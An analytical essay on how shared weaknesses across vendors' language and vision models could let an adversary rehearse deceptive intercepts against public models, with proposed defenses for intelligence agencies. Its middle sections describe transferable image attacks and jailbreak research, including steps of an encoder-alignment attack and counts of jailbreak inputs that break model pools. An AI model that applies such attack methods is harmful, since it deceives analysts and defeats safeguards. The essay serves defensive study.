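Suppose an agency runs every intercepted message through models from three vendors, and an analyst reads any message that at least one model flags as suspicious. Each model misses 20% of false messages when tested alone. If the models fail independently, only 0.8% of false messages get past all three (0.2³ = 0.008).

Now suppose that 10% of false messages exploit a weakness common to all three models, so none of the models flags them. Each model still misses 20% overall, which means that it misses about 11.1% of the remaining messages (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111 ≈ 0.2). All three now fail together about 10.1% of the time:

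0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111³ ≈ 0.101

That is more than 12 times the rate for independent models. The agency wouldn't discover this by testing the models one at a time, because each would score the same as before. Buying a fourth model would hardly help. If the models were independent, it would cut the rate of joint failure from 0.8% to 0.16%, but with the common weakness the rate would stay just above 10%.

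Ghanem gives a general formula for two components, following earlier work by Eckhardt and Lee on software reliability. Let *f*(*x*) be the chance that one model misreads message *x*, and *g*(*x*) the chance that the other does. Then, if nothing but the message links their errors,

P(both fail) = E[*f*] · E[*g*] + Cov(*f*, *g*)

Here E is the average over all messages. The first term is the rate we would expect if the models failed independently. The covariance is positive when messages that are hard for one model also tend to be hard for the other.

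Models can fail in the same way without a common origin. Ghanem cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson that compared 27 programs written independently to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. A well-made false report is hard for any reader to detect, human or model, so even models that have nothing in common will share some failures.

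An adversary with access to the public versions of all three models would also test drafts on them and send only those that got past all three. About one draft in 125 would do so if the models failed independently, compared with about one in ten if they had the common weakness. A language model can write 125 drafts quickly, so independence alone would not stop a patient deception unit.

Independent failures would probably help defenders more once the message reached the classified copies. A draft that gets past three independent models exploits three separate weaknesses, and it works only if all three also exist in the agency's copies. If each had an independent 70% chance of existing there, the draft would work about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34). A single weakness that appears in all three vendors' models, despite their different training, is more likely to have survived in the classified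 copies.

### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models, mostly through their answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. Among the questions that both models in a pair got wrong, it measured how often they chose the same wrong answer.

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
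|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed on errors slightly more often than models from different companies. The difference was about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face, after allowing for accuracy and, on Hugging Face, for features such as architecture. More accurate models also agreed on errors more often, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. This is a problem for agencies because they want the most accurate models from each vendor.

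Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, so good models may choose them for similar reasons. If so, part of the agreement comes from the questions. This matters to anyone studying how alike the models are internally, but less to an adversary, who aims to write a message with an attractive wrong interpretation.

One of their experiments resembles the triage of intercepts. They had 20 models from five companies score résumés for job openings, then simulated employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose independently at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75²⁰ ≈ 0.003). When the employers used different language models, around 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, just as most intercepts are unimportant. But the result shows that if one model ranks a document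 low, another is unlikely to rank it high.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, dealt with a different problem, which is that accurate models agree often simply because both are right. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate will both be right 81% of the time and both wrong 1% of the time, so their results match on 82% of questions. A fair measure counts only the agreement beyond that:

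κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the two models' results actually matched on 91% of questions, κ would be (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.5. A value of 0 means the models agree no more than independent ones would, and 1 means they agree completely. Goel and colleagues refined this older measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to account for each model's confidence.

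The researchers applied their similarity measure to 130 models, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this trend, and a different architecture did not seem to be enough to avoid it. Like most of Kim and colleagues' data, these results come from multiple-choice tests, and the researchers say that measuring similarity in free text remains an open problem. Intelligence summaries are free text, and their most serious errors may be omissions, which multiple-choice tests cannot detect.

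Forecasting is close to an intelligence analyst's work. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of 568 events from a public forecasting site. The three models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters, and describes the models as effectively one forecaster with some random variation.

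That description is too strong for the evidence. Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Two forecasters who knew nothing and answered 50% every time would have perfectly correlated errors, because the outcome is the same for both. Some of the 0.77 correlation therefore reflects events that were hard to predict. A more informative result is that all three models overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. An adversary could use a bias like that to make a false alarm more believable, although all three models are now old.

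Studies from 2026 support the finding that models share errors, but the size of the effect varies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. The models did differ, and for 98.4% of the questions at least one of them had the right answer, but the vote didn't always pick it.

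*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates and found a correlation of 0.59 between the errors of different models. The study converts this into an effective number of independent estimates. For *n* models whose errors have correlation *r*, the formula is

N = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

At a correlation of 0.59, thirty estimates from different models are equivalent to only about 1.65 independent ones. An agency that divided its work equally among three vendors would have three suppliers by share of use, but only about 1.4 independent opinions for errors of this kind.

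*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which examined models that judge other models' answers, found a lower correlation. Different models had an average error correlation of 0.24. Two judges trained from the same base model in the same way, differing only in their random starting point, had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39. In the three-model example, the correlation between any two models is about 0.44, so a common weakness of that size is not extreme.

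### Whether the vendor's name is a useful guide

An agency that wants variety will probably begin by choosing different vendors. The evidence suggests that this often helps a little but isn't dependable.

The clearest evidence comes from software, where *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that programs written by one model failed together more often than programs written by different models. Mixing models therefore improved reliability, but majority voting gave less than half the improvement that independent failures would have produced, and no combination beat the best single model.

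Other studies found no consistent advantage in using models from different vendors. In the numerical estimates, models of the same family were not distinguishably more alike than others. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, the effect of family varied by dataset. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a model from Google's Gemma family and a larger one from Alibaba's Qwen family had more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. That comparison involved very few models, so it is a reason not to rely on names, rather than evidence that different vendors' models are usually more alike.

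Some pairs of models, however, are safer combinations than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared the raw outputs of 38 models by measuring how well a compression program could shrink two outputs together, which shows how much structure they share. Pairs that shared less structure failed together less often across ten groups of tests, even after allowing for the models' ability and for similarities in meaning. An agency would have to use its own material to measure which pairs are safer for its work.

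### Altered images that mislead several vendors' models

Shared mistakes on ordinary questions don't prove that a deliberate attack on one vendor's model will also work on another's. Researchers have most often used images to test whether such attacks transfer, and their results seem contradictory at first.

*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) reports attempts to make images that cause a model to answer harmful requests, using more than 40 open models that accept both images and text. An image always worked on the model it was computed for, but had little or no effect on any other. An image computed against eight models at once worked on those eight and failed on the rest. The attack did not transfer even between models with the same image encoder, the component that turns a picture into numbers.

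The researchers found partial transfer only between near-identical models. In one test, four models shared the same components and training data, except that three received some extra data. An image computed on the first model raised the others' harmfulness score from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% for the first model itself. Transfer became strong only when the researchers attacked eight models that all closely resembled the target. They stressed that their failure did not prove such attacks impossible, and later work has had some success. In *Seeing No Evil* (2026), images computed on one open model drew harmful answers from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 in about 17% to 35% of attempts on average.

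Attacks that only make a model misdescribe a picture have transferred much better. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025), cited in *SGHA-Attack* (2026), reports in its full title a success rate of over 90% against three OpenAI models. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) used ALBEF, an open research model, to prepare images that misled both Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) also used ALBEF to alter pairs of pictures and captions, then asked small versions of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 whether each caption matched its picture.

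| Purpose of the attack | Commercial model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong description | Claude 3.5 | 68% |
| Wrong description | GPT-4o | 67% |
| Wrong judgement of a caption | GPT-4.1 Nano and Mini | 69% and 69% |
| Wrong judgement of a caption | GPT-5 Nano and Mini | 33% and 47% |

The first two rows average the results of stricter and looser tests of whether the description had moved away from the picture. Claude and GPT-4o had nearly equal results, which suggests that choosing a different vendor gave no protection here. The small GPT-5 models resisted the older attack in the table much better than their predecessors, so choosing a newer model did give protection.

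More recent attacks target newer models. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) describe one in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. They start with one picture and choose a second whose content they want a model to report. They then adjust the first picture slightly until several public image encoders produce nearly the same numbers for it as for the second. They use several encoders to avoid relying on the quirks of one. They also vary brightness and colour during the computation, so that the change still works when the picture is processed differently. The altered images look almost unchanged to a person but lead commercial models to describe something else.

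One version of the attack in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) prepares the altered picture without querying the commercial models. The attacker studies how an open model responds to different parts of a picture, alters the picture accordingly, and then shows it to the commercial models. An adversary outside an air gap would be in a similar position.

### Why the two kinds of image attack differ

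The two kinds of attack probably succeed or fail in different parts of the model. An image meant to produce a harmful answer has to overcome the language model's safety training and then steer the model through many different requests, and each vendor trains its language model differently. Producing a wrong description only requires changing the numbers that the encoder passes to the language model. The language model can then work correctly and still give a wrong description, because its input is wrong.

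Image encoders have more in common than language models do. *Wearable Logo, Silent Hijack* (2026) notes that several research models from different developers use the same encoder, OpenAI's CLIP. In its tests, images altered to mislead a classifier also misled captioning and question-answering models without further changes. This worked on both infrared and ordinary images, so an agency can't assume that an infrared camera provides an independent check if the same kind of model processes both. The encoders in GPT, Claude and Gemini are secret and may not be copies of CLIP, but the transfer results suggest that they respond to many of the same visual features.

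Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, tested how vulnerable the encoder is in four developers' open models. Addad and Kapusta work for Thales, a French defence company, and one of the paper's examples is a photograph of a tank that a model described as an ambulance. The researchers had full access to each encoder and computed a separate attack for each, so they did not test whether an attack on one model works on another. Success depended heavily on the attacker's goal. Attempts to make a model describe a specific different picture succeeded about 2% of the time on Microsoft's model and up to 47% on IBM's, while attempts to produce any wrong description succeeded at least 93% of the time on all four.

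To hide its tanks, an army only needs a model to describe an image wrongly, but to make the model report tanks that aren't there, it needs a specific wrong description. Based on these tests, hiding tanks would work against every vendor's model, while success at inventing them would depend heavily on the vendor. All these experiments changed pixels directly, so they apply less to satellite images than to pictures the adversary publishes itself, such as social media photographs that an agency collects and sorts with a commercial model.

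The closest evidence about text such as the false supply messages still comes from the TRAP tests of web agents, in which most attacks that worked on GPT-5 also worked on other models.

### Counting the inputs that break a group of models

A transfer rate measures how often an attack that works on one model also works on another. An adversary facing several agencies also needs to know how many different deceptions it would take to mislead most of them. In October 2026, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues proposed a measure for this in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*.

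Systemic adversarial robustness (SAR) is the smallest number of distinct inputs that together break a chosen share of a pool of models, divided by the number of models in the pool:

SAR = *k* / *M*

Here *M* is the number of models in the pool, and *k* is the smallest number of inputs needed to break the required number of models. A model counts as broken if at least one of the inputs works on it. Suppose the aim is to break all eight models in a pool. If one input breaks five of them and a second breaks the other three, SAR is 2/8, or 0.25. If every model needs its own input, SAR is 1. A low value means that the models share weaknesses.

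Finding the true minimum is impractical, so the researchers used software that searches for one input that breaks as many models as possible, sets those models aside, and repeats the search on the rest. This can overestimate *k*, because the software may miss a more effective input.

The researchers first tried the measure on 20 small programs that recognise handwritten digits. After they trained all 20 on labels from a single teacher model, an attacker needed noticeably fewer inputs to break 85% of them. Each program was still about as hard to break as before, so tests of individual programs would not have shown the change.

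They then turned to language models. One pool had six models, five from Alibaba's Qwen family and one Llama. The other had eight models from five developers, including open-weight models from OpenAI and NVIDIA, both of which have agreements for the Pentagon's classified networks. The researchers trained each pool on outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, and then on outputs of Claude. At each stage they counted how many inputs it took, on average, to make the models comply with a harmful request:

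| Stage | Six models: break all | Six models: break half | Eight models: break all | Eight models: break half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | 3.258 | 1.2 | 5.408 | 2.0 |
| After DeepSeek-R1 outputs | 3.072 | 1.2 | 4.072 | 1.5 |
| After Claude outputs | 1.728 | 1.0 | 3.824 | 1.4 |

After the extra training, fewer than two inputs were enough to break all six models, about half as many as before. The eight more varied models held up better but still lost nearly 30% of their systemic robustness. The results for breaking half of a pool are more worrying, because an adversary rarely needs to deceive every model. Even before the extra training, one or two inputs usually broke half of either pool.

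DeepSeek-R1's outputs hardly affected the smaller pool but caused most of the damage in the larger one, while Claude's outputs did the opposite. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues conclude that neither teacher model is consistently worse. These results do not clearly show what the models learned that made them easier to break together.

SAR can fall because models come to share more weaknesses or because each model becomes easier to break. In a separate pool of ten small models, training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs lowered individual robustness by 5.3% and SAR by 15.0%, so individual weakness probably explains only part of the drop. A comparison pool in which every model learned from a different teacher would help separate the two effects.

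The attacks were not much like false intelligence reports. The main ones added a string of odd-looking text to a harmful request, and they succeeded if the model stopped refusing. The counts in the table therefore can't be used to estimate how many false messages would deceive a group of agencies. The same measure would work for that estimate if someone replaced the harmful requests with deceptive reports.

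The experiment suggests that models distilled from the same teacher come to share weaknesses with one another, which matters to an agency that uses several open-weight models. It didn't test whether they also share those weaknesses with the teacher. It is therefore unclear whether an adversary could prepare to deceive an agency's copy of Claude by practising on one of the Chinese models reportedly distilled from Claude.

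SAR fits when several agencies each rely on a different model. The adversary can then send one false message for each model and count on every agency to believe at least one. If a single agency runs all its models on every message, the adversary needs one message that gets past all of them at once, as in the three-model example. Sending several messages also carries a risk that SAR does not account for. Agencies share what they collect, and three false stories about the same brigade may contradict one another.

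## Ways to reduce the shared exposure and what they cost

A rehearsed deception must meet all five conditions, so an agency can prevent one by reliably breaking a single condition. The table shows which condition each measure affects.

| Condition for the deception | Measures that make it harder to meet |
|---|---|
| The adversary knows which model the agency uses | Switching between vendors, disclosing less |
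| The adversary can use that model or a relative | Models withheld from sale, custom-trained models |
| The deception carries over to the classified copy | Custom-trained models, testing before use |
| The input survives collection | Several sensors, each of which the adversary has to deceive |
| No independent check catches it | Cross-checks by other models, sensors, sources and people |

### Several vendors behind one interface

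A common interface is software that passes the same request to whichever model the agency selects, so officials can replace a model without rebuilding the tools around it. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a paper by a US Navy officer, notes that Hegseth's January memorandum orders programme managers to insist on modular designs. The interfaces must be documented well enough for another company to connect its product without the main contractor's help.

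The agencies want access to several vendors' models mainly to avoid depending on any one vendor, but they could also use it to guard against deception. If software picked one of three models at random for each batch of intercepts, an adversary who had rehearsed on only one would have a one-in-three chance of the batch going to that model. The agency would have to keep each batch together, because a model that received only 13 of 40 supply messages might miss a pattern that runs through all of them. An adversary could still rehearse on all three models, which would take more drafts but is feasible.

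Using three vendors takes the agency more time. Courtney writes that authorising software on a military network routinely takes three to six months or longer in all three services he examined. Three vendors could mean three such reviews, and new models could require more. The models also share a weakness in the software around them. If the retrieval program fails to find a report that contradicts the false messages, none of the models will receive it.

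### Checking one model with another

An agency can also run every message through two or more models and alert an analyst when any of them flags it. This helps only if the models miss different deceptions, and knowing that they come from different vendors doesn't reliably show whether they do. The agency would do better to test each candidate on the same few hundred deceptive reports and choose the pair with the fewest reports that both models miss, even if neither model is the best on its own. No agency has published such a test.

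Besides extra computing, the main drawback of using several models is false alarms. Suppose an agency collects a million honest messages a day, each of three models wrongly flags 2% of them, and analysts check every message that at least one model flags. Analysts have 20,000 false alarms to check each day if the models all flag the same messages, but about 59,000 if the models' errors are independent (1 − 0.98³ ≈ 0.059). Models that fail differently are therefore the most useful against deception but also produce the most work. An agency short of analysts will be tempted to raise the threshold for an alert, which will let more deceptive messages through.

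### Comparing sensors and sources

A radar image or a human source can contradict false messages that every language model accepts. Comparing messages with other kinds of intelligence is probably the strongest check, because rehearsing on a public model doesn't show an adversary what else the agency has collected. It also makes the fourth condition harder to meet, because the adversary has to get a consistent story through several kinds of collection.

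However, the sources have to be independent of one another. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024), a paper by researchers at the AI Now Institute and the messaging service Signal, points out that misinformation campaigns and military deception already make public material less useful for tactical decisions. If the deception unit also posts staged videos of the autumn exercise, a model that compares the intercepts with social media will detect no discrepancy.

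Sensor time is scarce, and agencies tend to send a second sensor where the first has found something. To catch what the first missed, an agency would have to reserve some radar or infrared passes for places where its software has reported nothing. Most of those passes would also find nothing, and commanders would give up images they had asked for.

### Reading a random sample

An agency can have people review a random sample of what the software has sorted, including items it dismissed. The adversary can't predict which messages the reviewers will read. If the deception unit sends 50 messages and reviewers read 5% of all traffic, they have about a 92% chance of reading at least one (1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92). But they also have to recognise it as false. If they recognise only one in ten of the false messages they read, the chance of catching the deception falls to about 22% (1 − 0.995⁵⁰ ≈ 0.22).

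An agency that handles a million messages a day would have to review 50,000 of them to sample 5%. At two minutes each, that would take more than 200 full-time reviewers. CNAS's *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security’s AI Era* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's unclassified platform processed more than 11 million documents in roughly its first six months. Reading 1% of them, at ten minutes each, would have occupied about 20 people full-time.

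An agency can reduce the labour by sampling unevenly. Suppose military traffic near one tense border makes up 2% of the total, or 20,000 messages a day. Reading a quarter of those takes a tenth of the labour of the 5% sample and, under the same assumptions, raises the chance of catching the deception to about 72% (1 − 0.975⁵⁰ ≈ 0.72). But the agency has to guess where the deception will be.

Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told an audience in August that a person would always "double-, triple-check" what the models produce, Defense One reports. He was talking about compliance with surveillance law, and a reviewer who confirms that the agency collected a message legally may have no reason to ask whether its contents are true.

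### Disclosing less

Agencies can make the first condition harder to meet by keeping secret which model performs which task. This detail is more useful to an attacker than the vendor's name, so an agency could protect it and still publish a list of its suppliers.

Keeping secret which models agencies use for which tasks is easy but offers limited protection. With only a few leading developers, an adversary can practise attacks on all their models, and court cases, job advertisements and recruited engineers will continue to reveal details. Secrecy also makes oversight harder. If every agency had chosen the same model for triage, outsiders could not point this out. Giving Congress a classified breakdown of models by task would avoid most of this loss of oversight.

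### Models withheld from sale

If a developer doesn't sell a model, or sells it only to selected customers, an adversary can't openly buy access to it. Anthropic's first Mythos model, which the NSA used, is an example. But models with similar capabilities soon follow. Defense One reported in August that Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers had since introduced a growing number of them.

That comparison is about finding and exploiting software flaws. An adversary who wants to distort a summary needs a model that makes similar mistakes in summaries, and apparently nobody has measured how closely Mythos's mistakes there match those of its released relatives. Highly capable models tend to share errors, so a released relative would probably be a usable surrogate, though less reliable than Mythos itself. The agency also loses some of the benefit of a large public user base, whose complaints can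 expose a model's faults.

Making a secret or custom-trained model less like public models tends to make it less capable. A lightly fine-tuned copy keeps nearly all of the public model's ability, along with most of its weaknesses. Heavier training on an agency's own material makes the copy less like anything an adversary can test, but it may damage skills that the material doesn't exercise. A model the agency trained from scratch would differ most from public models and would probably be the least capable at general work. This loss of general ability matters less for a narrow job, such as recognising one dialect, than for drafting reports on any country.

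### Testing before use

If evaluators found that a model classifies a certain kind of false message as routine, the agency could choose another model or add a check before deployment. The US government greatly expanded its AI testing in 2026, but mostly for a different purpose.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the executive order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 as EO 14409, gave several departments 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers may then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out any mandatory licence.

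The White House had finalised the voluntary framework by early August, Stanciuc reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026). According to Defense One, officials told developers that month that the framework would not include open-weight models. An adversary can rehearse attacks most easily on open-weight models.

The early access could help against deception by offsetting the head start that the Pentagon's 30-day rule gives an adversary. Evaluators could spend some of the time giving the model false reports before any adversary had an account, although the order doesn't ask them to.

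In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu argues that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch its errors. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models, while government agencies keep the final decision. These centres already work for the Pentagon in secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI developers. Liu concedes that another assessor would add time and expense, but considers both manageable. The same centres could test how models handle deceptive reports, since that also requires cleared staff who understand both AI and intelligence.

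### The dispute over publishing the results

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department, also tests new models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that it had agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI in May 2026. In June, administration officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the executive order, according to unnamed sources in The Wall Street Journal cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

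Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let the centre keep publishing "to the extent possible". In his letter, which Senator Budd's office (2026) released on 26 June, he argued that open findings help later researchers. He cited, for example, the centre's reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models, which let businesses avoid unsafe products.

His request seems to have had little effect. In November the Associated Press reported, in a story carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. By then it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, and officials there had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The centre is still willing to discuss methods in public, and on 24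 November it requested comment on draft guidance, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

The framework under the executive order is even more secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was unpublished in September. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for records and received 132 pages that officials had blacked out nearly completely, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to hand over key documents despite an agreement with the group.

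Supporters of the secrecy cite national security and say that the document is still changing. A Semafor columnist thinks there is not yet much to hide. After Axios first reported that the framework would stay private, Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told the Daily Signal that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none "to hide how the program works".

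Chilson's distinction would suit a test of whether false reports can deceive a model. The reports should stay secret, because a vendor could otherwise train its model to pass, and an adversary could learn what evaluators look for. Publishing even an overall score would help an adversary if it showed that a named model did poorly. But the government could disclose that the test exists, who runs it and whether an agency may deploy a model that fails.

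### Whether any test covers deceptive material

The government has not said publicly that it runs such a test. The executive order concerns what a model can do to computer networks, and a model that scores well on hacking could still accept false supply messages as true.

Civilian testing also covers other subjects. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a test of risks in chemistry. *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* (Bennet, 2026) reports that a new programme at NIST, the standards agency that houses the centre, starts with quantum science, genomics and public safety.

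Military rules come closer. Courtney describes a section of the defence act for the 2026 fiscal year that gave the Pentagon 180 days to write a policy on threats to AI systems, including prompt injection, jailbreaks and tampering. Such a policy would cover an intercepted letter with a hidden instruction to the model, but not necessarily one that contains deliberately false claims and no hidden instruction.

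NSPM-11, the White House memorandum of June 2026, directed the NSA's director and the Director of National Intelligence to submit standard test methods for national security AI within 120 days, by early October. The methods may never become public, since the memorandum calls for publication only "where appropriate". It also calls for an AI test range, if Congress funds it. The memorandum defines robustness as steady performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". A false supply message arrives in the usual format over the usual channel, so a test of unusual conditions might not cover it.

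| Test or rule | Subject | Does it cover false reports? |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Hacking ability | No |
| CAISSI's recent public work | Uplift, chemistry | No |
| NIST's new test programme | Quantum science, genomics, public safety | No sign of it |
| 2026 defence act | Prompt injection, jailbreaks, tampering and similar threats | Apparently only hidden instructions |
| NSPM-11 test methods | Reliability and security of national security AI | Not public |

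Agencies may run such tests in secret, and the NSA would have good reason to. If they do, the military services may not agree on what counts as a pass. Courtney found no joint standard for the attacks a test must include or the evidence it must produce, so one service need not accept another's results. He recommends adding adversarial security testing to the regular evaluation of AI systems.

Most of the work of testing for deception would come at the start, when intelligence officers would have to write several hundred convincing false reports, along with honest ones for comparison. Running the reports through each new model would then take hours, which is feasible even with a 30-day deadline. The officers would need to replace the reports regularly, because if an agency chose every model with the same test, its models would share whatever weaknesses the test missed.

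### The case for separate military models

Khlaaf and colleagues propose the more drastic remedy of keeping military AI separate from commercial foundation models. They think the debate about AI and national security has focused on hypothetical chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and neglected the military's actual uses of AI in intelligence, surveillance and targeting.

One argument is that even if a military fine-tunes a commercial model on its own data, the public can still access the underlying model. Keeping that model's weights secret doesn't solve this, because attackers can extract training data or copy the model's behaviour through the ordinary interface.

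They also object that nobody can trace everything that went into a commercial model. Militaries normally require a record of how a safety-critical system was made, so they can check it for tampering. A commercial model learns from vast amounts of web text and from the ratings of many workers, and an adversary could plant material in the text or be one of the workers. Unlike rehearsal, this attack changes the model itself, and the threat would remain even if an agency kept its choice of model secret.

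Personal data is the paper's other main concern. Commercial models contain information about ordinary people that an adversary could extract and use for surveillance or targeting. Removing this information is difficult, and the paper cites research in which attempts to make models "unlearn" data exposed that data instead.

Khlaaf and colleagues conclude that it "may be necessary" to insulate military AI and personal data from commercial models. In a summary, the AI Now Institute changes this to "will be necessary", which is stronger than the evidence supports. Khlaaf and colleagues recommend first assessing whether an exclusively military model is feasible and more accurate. They concede that it would still make mistakes and could still leak data through its answers.

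Later experiments don't support their claim that attackers can always find inputs that work on every current foundation model. Image jailbreaks mostly failed to transfer between open models, and text jailbreaks weakened sharply between generations of Gemma. Their point about access holds up better, because an adversary can't rehearse attacks directly on a model that was never on sale and isn't related to one that was.

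Khlaaf has since also criticised the pace of adoption. In remarks about the Pentagon's four foundation-model contracts of 2025, republished by the AI Now Institute, she said that proper testing usually takes much longer than those contracts seemed to allow. She also pointed out that the Pentagon had recently halved its office for operational testing.

Others want more independence from vendors for different reasons. An April opinion article in Fortune (2026) argued that the Pentagon buys access to AI it does not control, which gives a few private companies "effective veto power" over its use. An open-weight model would solve that problem, because the Pentagon could run its own copy without anyone's permission. But it would also make it easier for attackers to rehearse their attacks.

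### The replies

Under official policy (NSPM-11), agencies are to adapt commercial or open-source AI, but may customise or build their own where security or the mission makes a commercial product unsuitable. This is mostly because a government laboratory would start well behind the leading companies, and analysts would work with weaker tools until it caught up. A weaker model may also be easier to deceive, because it is less likely to detect, for example, that an order for blood supplies makes no sense in an exercise.

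A related objection is delay. In *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*, Ondrejka (2026) supports giving national security staff the most capable models "without delay", so that they can see, decide and act before an adversary responds. The argument is good when applied to cyber defence, where a late response can lead to the loss of a network. It is less convincing for analysis of an adversary's messages, because the adversary wants the agency to act quickly on a false report.

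A separate model would probably also share some of the commercial models' errors and be exposed to the same planted material. To write fluently in many languages, it would need enormous amounts of text, most of it from the same public web that commercial developers use. Khlaaf and colleagues offer a partial answer, that narrow models built for one military purpose can do better at that task than general ones. A narrow model needs less text, so an agency could realistically know where all of it came from.

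The last reply is that popular products become safer because many people find their faults. Budd's letter makes a version of this argument for published evaluations. Academics can test a commercial model and its vendor can correct it, while a secret model has only a few cleared testers. But users mostly find faults in their own work, and very few use a model to summarise an army's supply traffic. Adversaries also learn of published faults when the vendor does, and a fault stays in the classified copy until the agency installs a corrected model.

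Separation seems most worthwhile for narrow tools that sort messages or recognise speech, where a deception does great harm and an agency has plenty of its own data. The loss of capability is harder to justify for general analysis. Agencies that separate their models from the public's may still share them with each other, because NSPM-11 calls for customised and in-house tools to be shared across the national security agencies where possible. If they all used one military model, an adversary would at first find it hard to rehearse a deception, but anyone who stole the weights could prepare one against every agency at once.
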